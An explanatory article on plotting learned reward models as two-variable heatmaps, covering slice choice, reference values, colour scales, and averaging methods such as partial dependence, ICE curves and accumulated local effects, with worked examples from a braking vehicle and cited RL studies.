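# Reward-model heatmaps: plotting a learned reward over two state variables with the other inputs held constant

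## What a learned reward model is and why its shape is plotted

A reward model is a function, usually a neural network, that takes a description of a situation and returns a number for how good that situation is. Researchers train one from feedback, mostly from humans, when they want a machine to perform a task whose goal they cannot write as a formula. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. It is not clear which function of the robot's sensor readings should serve as the reward.

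A reward-model heatmap plots such a function over two of its inputs, for instance a robot's speed and its distance from the nearest obstacle. These two inputs vary across a grid, every other input stays at one chosen value, and each cell's colour shows the reward the model predicts there. Such plots mostly appear as supporting figures in papers about something else, often in an appendix.

### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

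Reward models are used in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to behave from numerical scores. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) simulated a simple case, a robot that has to cross off-road terrain to a goal without hitting obstacles. The robot's state describes its situation at one moment, including its position and heading. Each measured quantity in the state is a state variable. An action is what the robot does next, here a speed and a rate of turn. A transition is a state, an action and the state that follows, which may depend partly on chance.

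A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. For each state it gives either one action or a probability for each possible action.

The reward is a single number for a single transition. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write it as $R(s,a)$, a function of state and action, while Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, write $R(s,a,s')$, which adds the next state $s'$. If the reward depends on the action as well as the state, drawing a map over states requires assuming some action.

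An agent normally cares about more than its next reward. The return of a whole sequence of transitions is the sum of their rewards, with later ones counting for less:

$$g = \sum_{t} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. The value of a state, $V_\pi(s)$, is the agent's expected return when it starts there and follows policy $\pi$, and an optimal policy has the highest expected return. A state's value can differ from the reward for the next move. Suppose the robot earns 1 for the transition that enters the goal and 0 for every other transition, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and the robot's policy drives straight to a goal three transitions away. The reward for its next move is 0, but the value of its state is $0.9^2 = 0.81$, because the reward of 1 arrives on the third transition and is discounted twice.

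In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes the reward $R$ by hand, but in reward learning nobody knows $R$, so the agent trains on an estimate of it, $\hat r$.

### Three ways to train a reward model

The most familiar kind of feedback is the preference comparison, in which a person watches two short clips of behaviour and says which is better. The contractors of Christiano and colleagues watched clips of one to two seconds and took three to five seconds over a typical answer, so that a whole task needed between half an hour and five hours of human time. To turn such answers into a reward function, one needs a formula for how likely a person is to prefer clip $\sigma^1$ to clip $\sigma^2$. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 method for deriving scores from pairwise comparisons:

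$$\hat P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(s^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

Only the difference between the two totals matters, much as the gap in Elo points between two chess players gives an estimate of who will win. Training then means adjusting the network's weights to minimise the cross-entropy loss over all the comparisons in the dataset,

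$$\text{loss}(\hat r) = -\sum \left[\mu(1)\log \hat P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) + \mu(2)\log \hat P(\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1)\right]$$

where $\mu(1)$ is 1 if the person chose the first clip, 0 if the person chose the second, and one half for a tie, and $\mu(2)$ is the remainder. Say the model's rewards add up to 5 over one clip and 3 over the other. The formula gives a probability of about 0.88 that the person picks the first. If the person does, the comparison adds about 0.13 to the loss; if not, it adds about 2.13. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, on the grounds that people slip at a steady rate however obvious the answer. Under that assumption no single comparison can add more than about 3.

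The person judges a whole clip, whereas a heatmap shows the reward for single steps. The comparisons only loosely determine how credit is divided among the steps, as Nayak and colleagues acknowledge. They trained their model on 350 comparisons, with inputs such as distance to the goal and minimum collision distance. They also added two penalties to the loss, one on large rewards and one on jumps in reward from one step to the next. A gentle slope in a plot of their model could therefore reflect the second penalty as well as people's preferences.

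Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, also question the formula itself, because they doubt that people judge a clip by its summed reward. They describe two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car heads for the wall but has not hit it yet, so the clip contains no penalty. In the other, the car escapes a crash with a scrape, which loses it some reward. The first clip has the higher sum, but they guess that most people prefer the second. They propose scoring a clip by regret instead, meaning how far the driver's choices fell short of the best available, and this predicted real people's preferences better in a grid-world task. If people choose the escaping car and the training formula is based on sums, the model can fit their choice only by lowering the reward on the approach to the wall or raising it on the escape.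 A dark zone in front of the wall on a plot may then reflect the crash expected to follow, which makes it closer to a value than to a reward.

Demonstrations are another source. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from recorded behaviour. Arora and Doshi (2021), in a survey of the field, suggest recordings of cars on freeway entry ramps, from which one could learn how a typical driver trades safety against speed while merging. Many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal, a problem already central to *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, and Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a way to choose. They gave each path $\zeta$ a probability that grows exponentially with its total reward:

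$$P(\zeta \mid \theta) = \frac{1}{Z(\theta)} \exp \sum_{s \in \zeta} \theta^{\top} f_s$$

Here $f_s$ lists the features of state $s$, $\theta$ holds one weight per feature, and $Z(\theta)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Two paths with equal reward are equally likely, and a path with one more unit of reward is about 2.7 times as likely. This is close to the Bradley–Terry formula, except that it compares a path with all other possible paths instead of comparing one clip with another. Training maximises the probability of the demonstrations. Each step compares how often each feature occurs in the demonstrations with how often it is expected to occur under the current weights, then adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) and *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) still present this formulation.

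Ziebart and colleagues applied the method to over 100,000 miles of driving by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers. Their reward was a weighted sum of 22 features of a route, such as miles of each type of road and the number of hard left turns, so they could show what the model had learned in a bar chart of the penalty, in seconds, for each kind of turn and road. A reward learned by a neural network can't be summarized this way, because the effect of one input can depend on another. For example, the penalty for being near an obstacle may be small when the robot moves slowly and large when it moves fast, so no single weight on distance can describe it. Statisticians call this an interaction, and it is the main reason to plot two inputs together.

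The simplest feedback is a number. Someone, or some program, attaches a score $y_i$ to each of $N$ transitions, and training minimises the mean squared error:

$$\text{loss}(\hat r) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left(\hat r(s_i, a_i, s'_i) - y_i\right)^2$$

Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) used this kind of regression to train the models in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*. For Atari games, the labels came from the game and were 1 when the player scored a point and 0 otherwise.

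Different kinds of feedback all produce the same kind of object, a learned reward. *MAVRL* (2026) infers a reward over the same 10-by-10 grid separately from two demonstrations, 256 comparisons and 128 ratings, and shows the results side by side as coloured grids.

### Why look at the reward itself

Researchers usually check a learned reward indirectly, by training a policy on it and watching rollouts, which are recordings of the agent following that policy. Suppose the off-road robot stops five metres short of its goal. The reward model may peak at the wrong spot, in which case the robot has done exactly what the model rewards, or the reward model may be fine and the learning algorithm may have got stuck on a poor policy. Michaud and colleagues complain that the rollout looks the same either way.

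Learning algorithms can fail even when the reward is not at fault. In *Cliff Diving*, Sullivan, Terry and colleagues (2022) studied 27 common test environments with built-in rewards and found many points in training where a further step in the direction the algorithm estimates to be best makes performance collapse. They compared two algorithms, A2C and PPO, at such points. According to their slides, in the setting with the widest gap, A2C lost 3.9% of its reward after a few more steps, while PPO gained 0.1%. A2C lost half a percent or less in the other settings, so this is evidence that the failure happens, but not that it is always large. Still, Christiano and colleagues used A2C for their Atari experiments, and anyone who saw only the bad rollouts could easily have blamed the reward.

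Good rollouts can also mislead. Gleave and colleagues imagine a user who prefers state A, then B, then C, and a model that has learned the order A, C, B. As long as the agent can reach A, it goes there and its behavior looks right. If A is blocked, the agent goes to C, the state the user likes least. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that a rollout covers only the transitions the trained policy visits. A well-trained policy may never go near the places where the reward is wrong.

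Even so, researchers rely on rollouts. Nayak and colleagues report that adding their learned reward to the hand-written one raised the robot's success rate from 67.5% to 77.5%. This is good evidence that the combination helps, but it gives little information about what the model would predict if the robot were closer to an obstacle than it was in any of those runs.

A reward model, by contrast, returns a number for any input, even before a policy exists. Kaufmann and colleagues list being able to evaluate the model in isolation as one benefit of learning rewards and policies separately. Michaud and colleagues add a more speculative reason, that goals may be simpler than the means of reaching them. They borrow an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk: a visitor being driven to the airport through an unfamiliar city cannot predict each turn but knows where the car will end up.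 If the same holds for machines, a reward function should be easier to interpret than the policy it produces, and increasingly so as agents become more capable. Michaud and colleagues expect this but do not test it.

### What "shape" means

The shape of a reward is where it peaks, how steeply it changes, where it is flat and where it drops. Where the reward is flat, neighbouring states score alike, so the agent gets no hint about which way to go. Where it slopes, the difference in scores provides one. "Reward shaping" relies on the same fact but means something different, which is altering a reward to make learning easier. In some of their tasks, Christiano and colleagues found that human feedback trained a better agent than the true reward did, and they suggest that the people giving feedback may have supplied a "better-shaped reward".

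*Outcome-Driven Reinforcement Learning via Variational Inference* (2021) plots the reward for an agent that moves around a two-dimensional box from the top left towards a target near the bottom right. The plot colours each position by its reward, with the action fixed at zero, and the method revises the reward during training. After four to eight thousand steps, the reward was almost flat near the target and sloped only far away from it, which encouraged the agent to leave its corner first. By twenty thousand steps, the slope near the target had become much steeper, and the reward in the top left corner had fallen from −1.6 to −107. *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) colours 8,000 positions of a robot arm's hand by learned features that feed into the reward, with the inputs that do not matter to each feature set to zero.

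Some other plots look similar or have similar names. A saliency map, such as those of Michaud and colleagues, colours each pixel of an input image by how strongly the predicted reward responds to a change in that pixel. A heatmap of a value function colours each state by the return the agent can expect from there, so *Fast Task Inference with Variational Intrinsic Successor Features* (2019) shows 49 reward functions on a small grid in one figure and their value functions in another. A "reward surface", in the sense of Sullivan and colleagues, plots the policy's return over two directions in the policy network's parameter space, so a cliff means that a small change to the network's weights sharply lowers the return.

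## How a two-variable reward heatmap is made

Making a reward heatmap takes five steps:

1. Choose two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, a range for each, and a grid over those ranges, say 100 values of one by 100 values of the other.
2. Choose a reference value for every other input. Call the list of these values $c$.
3. Run the reward model once per cell, with that cell's $x_1$ and $x_2$ and the same $c$ every time.
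4. Rescale the predictions if necessary, for instance so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1.
5. Turn each number into a colour and draw the grid next to a colour bar.

The plotted function is

$$h(x_1, x_2) = \hat r(x_1, x_2, c)$$

and the picture is a slice heatmap, because it cuts a flat slice through a function with more dimensions. A 100 by 100 grid needs 10,000 evaluations. That is cheap for most networks, but varying every input at once is out of the question. One of the simulated robots in *Outcome-Driven Reinforcement Learning via Variational Inference* has four legs and a state of 23 numbers, and 100 values for each number would take $10^{46}$ evaluations.

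### A vehicle on a dry and a wet road

Take an invented example. A vehicle's reward depends on its speed $v$ in metres per second, its distance $d$ in metres from an obstacle straight ahead, and whether the road is dry or wet:

$$r = \frac{v}{30} - 5 \cdot \mathbf{1}\left[\frac{v^2}{2\mu g} > d\right]$$

The square bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The fraction $v^2/(2\mu g)$ is the vehicle's braking distance, where $\mu$ is the coefficient of friction between tyres and road (0.7 when dry, 0.35 when wet) and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 m/s². So the reward rises with speed, up to 1 at 30 m/s, but drops by 5 whenever the vehicle could not stop before the obstacle.

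Suppose a network has learned this reward perfectly, and someone plots it over speeds from 0 to 30 m/s and distances from 0 to 150 m, with the road set to dry. A curve separates the states where the vehicle can stop in time from those where it can't. The colour brightens slowly with speed where the vehicle can stop, and the reward drops by 5 at the curve. At 20 m/s, this drop is at a distance of 29 m. On a second map, with the road set to wet, the drop at that speed is at 58 m, because half the friction doubles the braking distance.

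| Speed | Drop on the dry slice | Drop on the wet slice |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 7 m | 15 m |
| 20 m/s | 29 m | 58 m |
| 30 m/s | 66 m | 131 m |

A vehicle doing 20 m/s at 40 m from the obstacle therefore gets 0.67 on the dry map and −4.33 on the wet one.

The axis ranges affect what a viewer can see. If the distance axis stopped at 50 m, the whole 20 m/s column of the wet map would have the same low colour, and a viewer might conclude that 20 m/s is bad at any distance.

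A coarse grid can also hide differences between maps. A 10 by 10 grid over the original ranges has cells 3 m/s wide and 15 m tall. In the column centred on 10.5 m/s, the braking distance is 8 m on a dry road and 16 m on a wet one. Both distances fall between 7.5 m and 22.5 m, the centres of the lowest two cells, so this column looks identical on the two maps. With a 100 by 100 grid, the cells are 1.5 m tall and the difference is obvious.

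A real network would probably learn a steep slope instead of the sudden drop. Halving the cell size and plotting again can help show how steep it is. If the transition then appears half as wide, the first grid was too coarse to show its true width.

### Slices of hand-written rewards

The vehicle's reward formula is short enough to understand without a plot, but hand-written rewards for harder tasks can have many terms, and their shapes can surprise the people who wrote them. In *Lucy-SKG*, Moschopoulos, Lazaridis and colleagues (2023) trained an agent to play Rocket League, a video game in which players use cars to play football. They built a software library that draws contour plots of the hand-written rewards that Rocket League bots already used, with lines connecting points of equal reward.

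One of these functions rewarded a player for lining up the ball with the goal. Its plot was beam-shaped because the reward did not depend on the player's distance. Moschopoulos and colleagues replaced it with a combination of alignment and distance. They multiply the absolute values of the $n$ component rewards, take the $n$-th root, and make the result positive only if every component is positive. A well-aligned player who is far away now gets a much smaller reward. For example, an alignment score of 0.9 and a closeness score of 0.1 give 0.3, whereas a plain average gives 0.5.

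They also noticed that the existing distance rewards had no adjustable settings, so each always produced the same picture. Their replacement is

$$R = \exp\left(-0.5\,\frac{d}{c_d\, w_{dis}}\right)^{1/w_{den}}$$

where $d$ is now the distance between two objects, such as ball and goal, and $c_d$ is a constant that normalises it. The factor $w_{dis}$ ("dispersion") controls how far the reward spreads, and $w_{den}$ ("density") is meant to control how the curve bends. With a density of 1 and $d$ equal to $c_d$, a dispersion of 0.7 gives a reward of 0.49 and a dispersion of 1.2 gives 0.66. As printed, however, the formula depends only on the product of the two factors. Someone who doubled the dispersion and halved the density would get exactly the same plot.

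The finished agent beat Necto and Nexto, the two highest-ranked Rocket League bots at the time. But it also had training tasks that those bots lacked, so its success is weak evidence that plotting helps. The beam is better evidence because it is a specific fault that is easy to see in the plot.

### From HyperSlice to a single slice

The technique is older than neural reward models. In 1993, van Wijk and van Liere published *HyperSlice*, a method for visualizing any function that takes many numbers and returns one. It shows the function as a matrix of two-dimensional slices and treats all the inputs alike. A function of $n$ inputs has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of inputs, or 3 for the vehicle and 253 for the four-legged robot. Each point in a slice corresponds to exactly one pair of input values, so a viewer can work directly on the picture, for example to navigate through the function or look for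 its maxima.

A reward heatmap in a paper is normally a single static panel of such a matrix. The reader can't change which two inputs the author thought worth plotting or the reference values the author chose for the others.

*Hypersliceplorer* (Torsney-Weir, Möller and colleagues, 2018) uses the same layout to display shapes, including a four-dimensional sphere. The sphere, defined by $x_1^2 + x_2^2 + x_3^2 + x_4^2 \le 1$, shows how much a slice can depend on the reference values. With $x_3$ and $x_4$ both at 0, the slice over $x_1$ and $x_2$ is a disc of radius 1. With both at 0.6, the radius falls to 0.53, and with both at 0.8, the slice is empty.

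### Choosing the reference values

The inputs that are not plotted must be held at fixed values. Torsney-Weir, Sedlmair and Möller (2017), in *Sliceplorer*, call choosing these values the focus point selection problem. Three common choices are zero, the median of each input, and the values from a state in the recorded data.

Zero is the easiest value to choose for the inputs held constant, and sometimes it is meaningful. When Moschopoulos and colleagues plotted their distance rewards, they set two of the arena's three coordinates to 0, which leaves a line down the middle of the pitch. For other inputs, zero is unrealistic. If the vehicle's reward model took the friction $\mu$ as an input, setting it to 0 would mean a road with no grip. The braking distance would be infinite, so every moving vehicle would get the penalty and the curve would disappear from the heatmap.

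The median is more typical of the data, but medians taken one input at a time can combine into an impossible state. The four-legged robot's state includes its orientation as a quaternion, which is four numbers whose squares must add up to 1, and the squares of four separate medians generally do not. Means have a further problem with yes-or-no inputs. If 30% of the vehicle's records come from wet roads, the mean of the wet-road input is 0.3, even though the input can only be 0 or 1.

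A recorded state has neither problem, because the machine was actually in it. It may still be unusual, so it is safer to draw the same map for several recorded states and check whether the shape holds. *Sliceplorer* does something similar for one input at a time. It samples many reference points and overlays the resulting curves in one plot. When the user points at a curve, it highlights the curves from the same reference point in the plots for the other inputs. For the vehicle at 20 m/s, such a plot of reward against distance would contain two curves, one dropping at 29 m and the other at 58 m. Two-dimensional maps would cover each other if overlaid, so they have to be shown side by side or averaged. Averaging them gives partial dependence.

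### The action and the next state

In the two-dimensional box of *Outcome-Driven Reinforcement Learning via Variational Inference*, the state is just the agent's position, so only the action and the target need to be held constant. The action is the agent's velocity, so a map with the action set to zero shows the reward for standing still. Using zero probably makes little difference, because the agent moves at most 0.2 units per step in each direction and starts 7 units to the left of its target, so a different action would hardly change its position. The grid includes some cells in the centre that the agent can never occupy because an obstacle fills them.

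The choice of action matters much more in Cliff Walking. The agent crosses a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns, and ten cells of the bottom row are cliffs. Each move earns −1, and a move into a cliff earns −100 and ends the episode. *Learning Synthetic Environments and Reward Networks for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) examined 50 networks that had learned to produce rewards for this task. The networks gave a low reward for stepping from the third row up to the second and a high reward for stepping back down. This kept agents near the cliff, where they had less of the grid to explore, so they learned faster.

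A map with the action fixed at "up" would show a dark third row. With "down" it would show a bright second row, and with "left" or "right" it would not show the pattern. Since there are only four actions, one can draw a map for each. Continuous actions can't all be mapped, so one has to choose a few typical values. Another option is to use the action the current policy would take in each cell, but then the map changes whenever the policy does, even if the reward model stays the same.

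If the reward depends on the next state, it is better to compute that state for each cell by running a simulator, or a learned model of the environment, for one step. Holding the next state at one reference value would make nearly every cell represent an impossible transition. For a vehicle approaching the obstacle at 20 m/s, for example, a step of 0.1 s gives a next state in which the vehicle is 2 m closer.

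In Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SLOPE*, the action can decide whether the map has any shape at all. They study tasks that pay 1 for success and 0 otherwise, and they train the reward model to predict

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')] - \Phi(s)$$

where $\Phi$ is based on the agent's own current estimate of each state's value and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the possible next states. On a 10 by 10 grid they draw a heatmap of $\tilde r$ after 10, 20, 30, 40 and 100 rounds of training. High rewards first appear around the goal in the bottom right corner, then spread back towards the start in the top left.

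Suppose that $\Phi$ is the optimal value and $\gamma$ is 0.9. A cell three moves from the goal has a value of 0.81, and the next cell on the way has 0.9. The move towards the goal earns $0.9 \times 0.9 - 0.81 = 0$, as does the best move from any other cell, so a map of best moves would have a single colour. A move away from the goal, to a cell with a value of 0.729, earns about −0.15. Any gradient on a map of $\tilde r$ must therefore come from moves that are not the best, or from a $\Phi$ that differs from the optimal value. Readers can't interpret such a map unless they know which action it assumes.

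### Colours

The simplest colour scale runs evenly from the lowest prediction to the highest. The vehicle's rewards lie between −5 and 1, so with 256 shades, each shade covers about 0.023, and the full speed benefit of 1 spans about 43 shades. If the penalty were 100 instead of 5, the speed benefit would span only two or three shades. The map would look like two flat areas, and viewers couldn't see that the vehicle earns more for going faster.

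Cliff Walking has rewards of this kind. An even scale from −100 to −1 covers about 0.4 per shade, so any smaller difference between two ordinary moves disappears. Distortion was also a concern for the plot in *Learning Synthetic Environments and Reward Networks for Reinforcement Learning*. The networks return rewards even for actions in the goal state, where no agent ever acts because the episode has ended, and the plot includes these values only because they did not distort it.

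One remedy is to clip the scale, for example by giving all values below −2 the same darkest colour. This makes the benefit of speed visible again, but −5 and −100 look the same. A logarithmic scale gives them different colours while compressing the gap between them, though it needs adjusting for negative numbers. Another option is to leave the extreme cells blank and note this in the caption.

Several maps can share one colour scale or each have their own. In the box task, the top left corner is −1.6 in the early map and −107 in the final one. On a shared scale, −1.6 would look almost like zero, and the early map would seem flat even where it has a slope. On separate scales, the corner could have the same dark colour in both maps despite this difference. Rescaling each map to run from 0 to 1 has the same drawback. It helps to print the numbers, as *Outcome-Driven Reinforcement Learning via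 Variational Inference* does for this corner.

Some scales switch colour at zero, say from red to blue. This makes sense only if a reward of zero has a specific meaning. When a model learns from comparisons between clips of equal length, adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change its predictions about which clip people prefer, so the point where the colour switches is arbitrary.

Plotting software can also blend neighbouring cells to make a smoother picture. On the vehicle's map, this would make the sudden drop in reward look gradual, wrongly suggesting that stopping slightly too late is only slightly bad. A finer grid with unblended cells avoids this.

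### Projecting instead of slicing

Slicing works only if individual inputs are interpretable, and they may not be for a robot that sees through cameras. Li and colleagues build on TD-MPC2, a method in which a network first compresses the robot's observations. In their set-up, the network outputs 512 numbers, and a viewer would learn very little from a slice over two of them.

They used principal component analysis instead, a standard technique that finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. They recorded states while the robot was acting, projected them onto a plane, and drew the predicted rewards as a surface over it. They presumably interpolated the surface between the recorded states. Unlike with slicing, all the underlying predictions are for states that occurred. But each axis mixes many inputs, so the viewer can't read off a speed or a distance.

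States with different rewards can also appear at the same point. Suppose a projection of the vehicle's records mostly preserves speed and distance. Two records could both have a speed of 20 m/s and a distance of 40 m, one from a dry road with a reward of 0.67 and the other from a wet road with a reward of −4.33. They would appear at almost the same point, and the surface there would depend on how the software combines the two rewards.

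Li and colleagues compare three reward models on the same states. The surface for TD-MPC2 is almost flat, and the surface for MoDem, a related method that also uses demonstrations, is somewhat less flat. The surface for their own method, SLOPE, has clear differences in height. They left out the states in which the robot had succeeded, because the very high predictions there would have distorted the plot.

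Leaving out the successful states limits what the comparison can show. The true reward is 0 in every remaining state, and TD-MPC2 and MoDem are trained to predict the true reward, so a flat surface is correct for them. A model that had learned nothing and predicted 0 everywhere would produce the same surface, and Li and colleagues describe this failure as common when successes are rare. Only predictions in the successful states could distinguish the two cases. The plot does support Li and colleagues' narrower point that a planner gets little guidance from a flat surface, whether or not the predictions are accurate.

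## Averaging over the other inputs instead of fixing them

One can draw the heatmap once for each state in a dataset, using that state's values for the other inputs rather than chosen reference values, and average the heatmaps cell by cell. The result is the model's partial dependence on the two plotted inputs. Friedman's *Greedy function approximation* (2001) introduced partial dependence to interpret models built from many decision trees. Computing it requires only the model's predictions, so it works just as well for a neural reward model.

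### Partial dependence

Write $C$ for the inputs that are not on the axes. The partial dependence is

$$\text{PD}(x_1, x_2) = \mathbb{E}_{C}\left[\hat r(x_1, x_2, C)\right]$$

where $C$ follows its distribution in the whole dataset, regardless of which $x_1$ and $x_2$ it occurred with. If there are $N$ records and $c_i$ is the value of $C$ in record $i$, the estimate is

$$\widehat{\text{PD}}(x_1, x_2) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat r(x_1, x_2, c_i)$$

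With only one record, the average is the single term $\hat r(x_1, x_2, c_1)$, which is the formula for a slice heatmap.

Take the vehicle from the previous section, driving at 20 m/s, 40 m from the obstacle. Its reward is 0.667 on a dry road and −4.333 on a wet one. If 20% of the records come from wet roads, the partial dependence is

$$0.8 \times 0.667 + 0.2 \times (-4.333) = -0.333$$

No state receives this reward, because a vehicle that can stop in time gets between 0 and 1, and one that can't gets between −5 and −4.

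The averaged map has three bands. At 20 m/s they look like this:

| Distance | Dry | Wet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 29 m | −4.33 | −4.33 | −4.33 |
| 29 to 58 m | 0.67 | −4.33 | −0.33 |
| Over 58 m | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The edges of the middle band are the two braking distances, so the band widens with speed, from 7 m at 10 m/s to 66 m at 30 m/s. A viewer who didn't know about the road input would probably conclude that the model gives a mild penalty in this band, when the penalty there is either 0 or 5. The value in the band also depends on the dataset. With records from a rainier month, say 60% wet, it would be −2.33 for the same reward model.

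If the roads had many levels of grip, the bands would merge into a slope. With friction spread evenly between 0.35 and 0.7, the average at 20 m/s would rise from −4.33 at 29 m to 0.67 at 58 m, even though the reward on any one road would still change in a single step.

Averaging loses little if the other inputs don't change the shape of the map. Friedman names two such cases. In one, the reward is a function of the plotted inputs plus a function of the others, so all slices are the same up to a constant. In the other, the reward is the product of two such functions, so the slices differ only by a factor. The vehicle's reward fits neither case because the road changes where the drop is.

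Partial dependence can still reveal interactions between the two inputs on the axes. One of the original examples in *Greedy Function Approximation* is a model that predicts the titanium content of 13,317 garnets from the rest of their chemical composition. In the plot over gallium and zirconium, each element had almost no effect on the prediction when the other was at its lowest, and its effect grew as the other increased.

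Averaging takes more computation than a slice because each cell needs one prediction per record. A 100 by 100 grid with 1,000 records requires 10 million predictions. *Woodelf++* (2026) presents a faster algorithm, but only for decision trees. For a neural network, the obvious way to reduce the computation is to average over a random sample of the records.

Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026) show in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* that the sampling variance of the average is the variance of the individual predictions divided by the number of records. At 20 m/s and 40 m, the vehicle's predictions have a standard deviation of 2, so 100 independent records give a standard error of 0.2, and 10,000 give 0.02. In the outer bands, the dry and wet predictions agree, so the error is zero. But records from a vehicle are rarely independent. If they all come from ten drives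 of equal length, each entirely wet or entirely dry, the standard error is about 0.6 no matter how many records each drive contains. Heiß and colleagues also found that the choice between averaging over training data and held-out data mattered much less than the number of records.

### Individual curves

Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, proposed leaving out the averaging. An individual conditional expectation curve, or ICE curve, shows how the prediction for one record changes when one input varies and all the others keep their recorded values:

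$$\text{ICE}_i(x_1) = \hat r(x_1, x_{2,i}, c_i)$$

There is one curve per record, and their average is the partial dependence on $x_1$.

In one of their simulations, with 1,000 records, the outcome rises by 5 per unit of one input when a second input is positive and falls by 5 when it is negative, with about half the records in each case. The partial dependence on the first input is almost flat, so that input seems not to matter, but the individual curves show one group of lines rising and another falling. This example also qualifies what Friedman wrote about products. Apart from noise and one small term, the outcome is the first input times a factor of 5 or −5, but that factor averages to zero, which removes the first input's effect from the partial dependence.

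If all the curves are parallel, the input does not interact with any other. Differences in height can make this hard to see, so Goldstein and colleagues also centre the curves by subtracting from each one its value at a chosen point. For the vehicle, curves of reward against distance start at different heights because the recorded speeds differ. When the curves are centred at 150 m, where every vehicle can stop, they all start at 0 and each drops to −5 at its own braking distance.

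Colouring the curves by another input can show whether that input is responsible for the differences between them. For a model of Boston house prices, Goldstein and colleagues coloured each curve by whether homes in the area had more rooms than the median. The predicted price rose with the age of the homes in areas with larger homes and fell in areas with smaller ones.

The equivalent for two inputs is one slice heatmap per record, with the other inputs held at that record's values. But 1,000 maps are too many to look through, and *VINE* (2019) points out that even curves overlap when there are many records. Friedman originally advised drawing slices for a few randomly chosen records and comparing them with the average.

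### Conditional averages

Partial dependence combines 20 m/s with every road in the dataset, but perhaps drivers slow down in the rain. A conditional average uses only the records that actually had the plotted values:

$$M(x_1, x_2) = \mathbb{E}\left[\hat r(x_1, x_2, C) \mid X_1 = x_1, X_2 = x_2\right]$$

To estimate it, one averages the predictions for the recorded states near each cell. Suppose that only 2% of the records at 20 m/s are wet, whatever the distance. The conditional average at 40 m is then

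$$0.98 \times 0.667 + 0.02 \times (-4.333) = 0.567$$

The recorded vehicles in that situation scored 0.567 on average. The partial dependence of −0.333 is the average score if vehicles from all the records were put in that situation with their roads unchanged. Both averages are correct, but 0.567 is so close to the dry value that a reader would learn almost nothing from it about whether the model penalises fast driving on wet roads.

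A conditional average can also show effects that don't exist. Suppose a different reward model subtracts 1 on wet roads and ignores speed. If 40% of the records at 10 m/s are wet and 2% of those at 20 m/s, the conditional average is −0.40 at 10 m/s and −0.02 at 20 m/s. The map would suggest that the model rewards speed, when the difference arises only because people drive more slowly on wet roads. If 20% of all records are wet, the model's partial dependence would be −0.20 at every speed, which correctly shows no effect. Friedman preferred partial dependence for this reason, and Xin, Hooker and Huang (2024) make the same objection to conditional averages in *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning*.

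### Accumulated local effects

Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, wanted to avoid both this problem and the unrealistic combinations in partial dependence. The solution is to average changes in the prediction instead of the prediction itself. For one input, the accumulated local effect is

$$\text{ALE}(x_1) = \int_{z_0}^{x_1} \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial \hat r}{\partial x_1} \,\middle|\, X_1 = z\right] dz - \text{constant}$$

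We split the range of $x_1$ into intervals with about equally many records. For each record in an interval, we predict the reward with $x_1$ moved to the interval's upper edge and subtract the prediction with $x_1$ moved to its lower edge. We then average these differences within each interval, take a running total of the averages from left to right, and shift the resulting curve so that its mean is zero.

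For the model that only penalises wet roads, each difference compares two speeds on the same road, so it is always zero and the curve is correctly flat.

Apley tested accumulated local effects on 200 records with two nearly equal inputs and an output of $x_1 + x_2^2$ plus some noise. Over 50 repetitions, a neural network explained about 97% of the variance in new data, close to the best possible. In many repetitions its partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to be of much use, but its accumulated local effects were close to the truth every time. Computing the partial dependence at $x_1 = 0.3$ requires predictions over the whole range of $x_2$, and the training records with $x_1$ near 0.3 only had values of $x_2$ near 0.3.

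For two inputs, the building block is a difference of differences. If a cell runs from $a_1$ to $b_1$ and from $a_2$ to $b_2$, each record in it contributes

$$\left[\hat r(b_1, b_2, c_i) - \hat r(a_1, b_2, c_i)\right] - \left[\hat r(b_1, a_2, c_i) - \hat r(a_1, a_2, c_i)\right]$$

The vehicle's rewards on a dry road at two speeds and two distances are:

| Speed | 20 m away | 40 m away |
|---|---|---|
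| 10 m/s | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 20 m/s | −4.33 | 0.67 |

Going from 10 to 20 m/s raises the reward by 0.33 at 40 m and lowers it by 4.67 at 20 m. These changes differ by 5, but without an interaction they would be equal.

Apley's method adds these numbers up across the grid and then removes the separate effects of the two inputs. The resulting heatmap shows only the interaction, though it can look like a reward heatmap. A bright cell means that the reward is higher than the two separate effects would predict, and the reward there may still be low. Adding the two separate curves back in recovers the overall shape.

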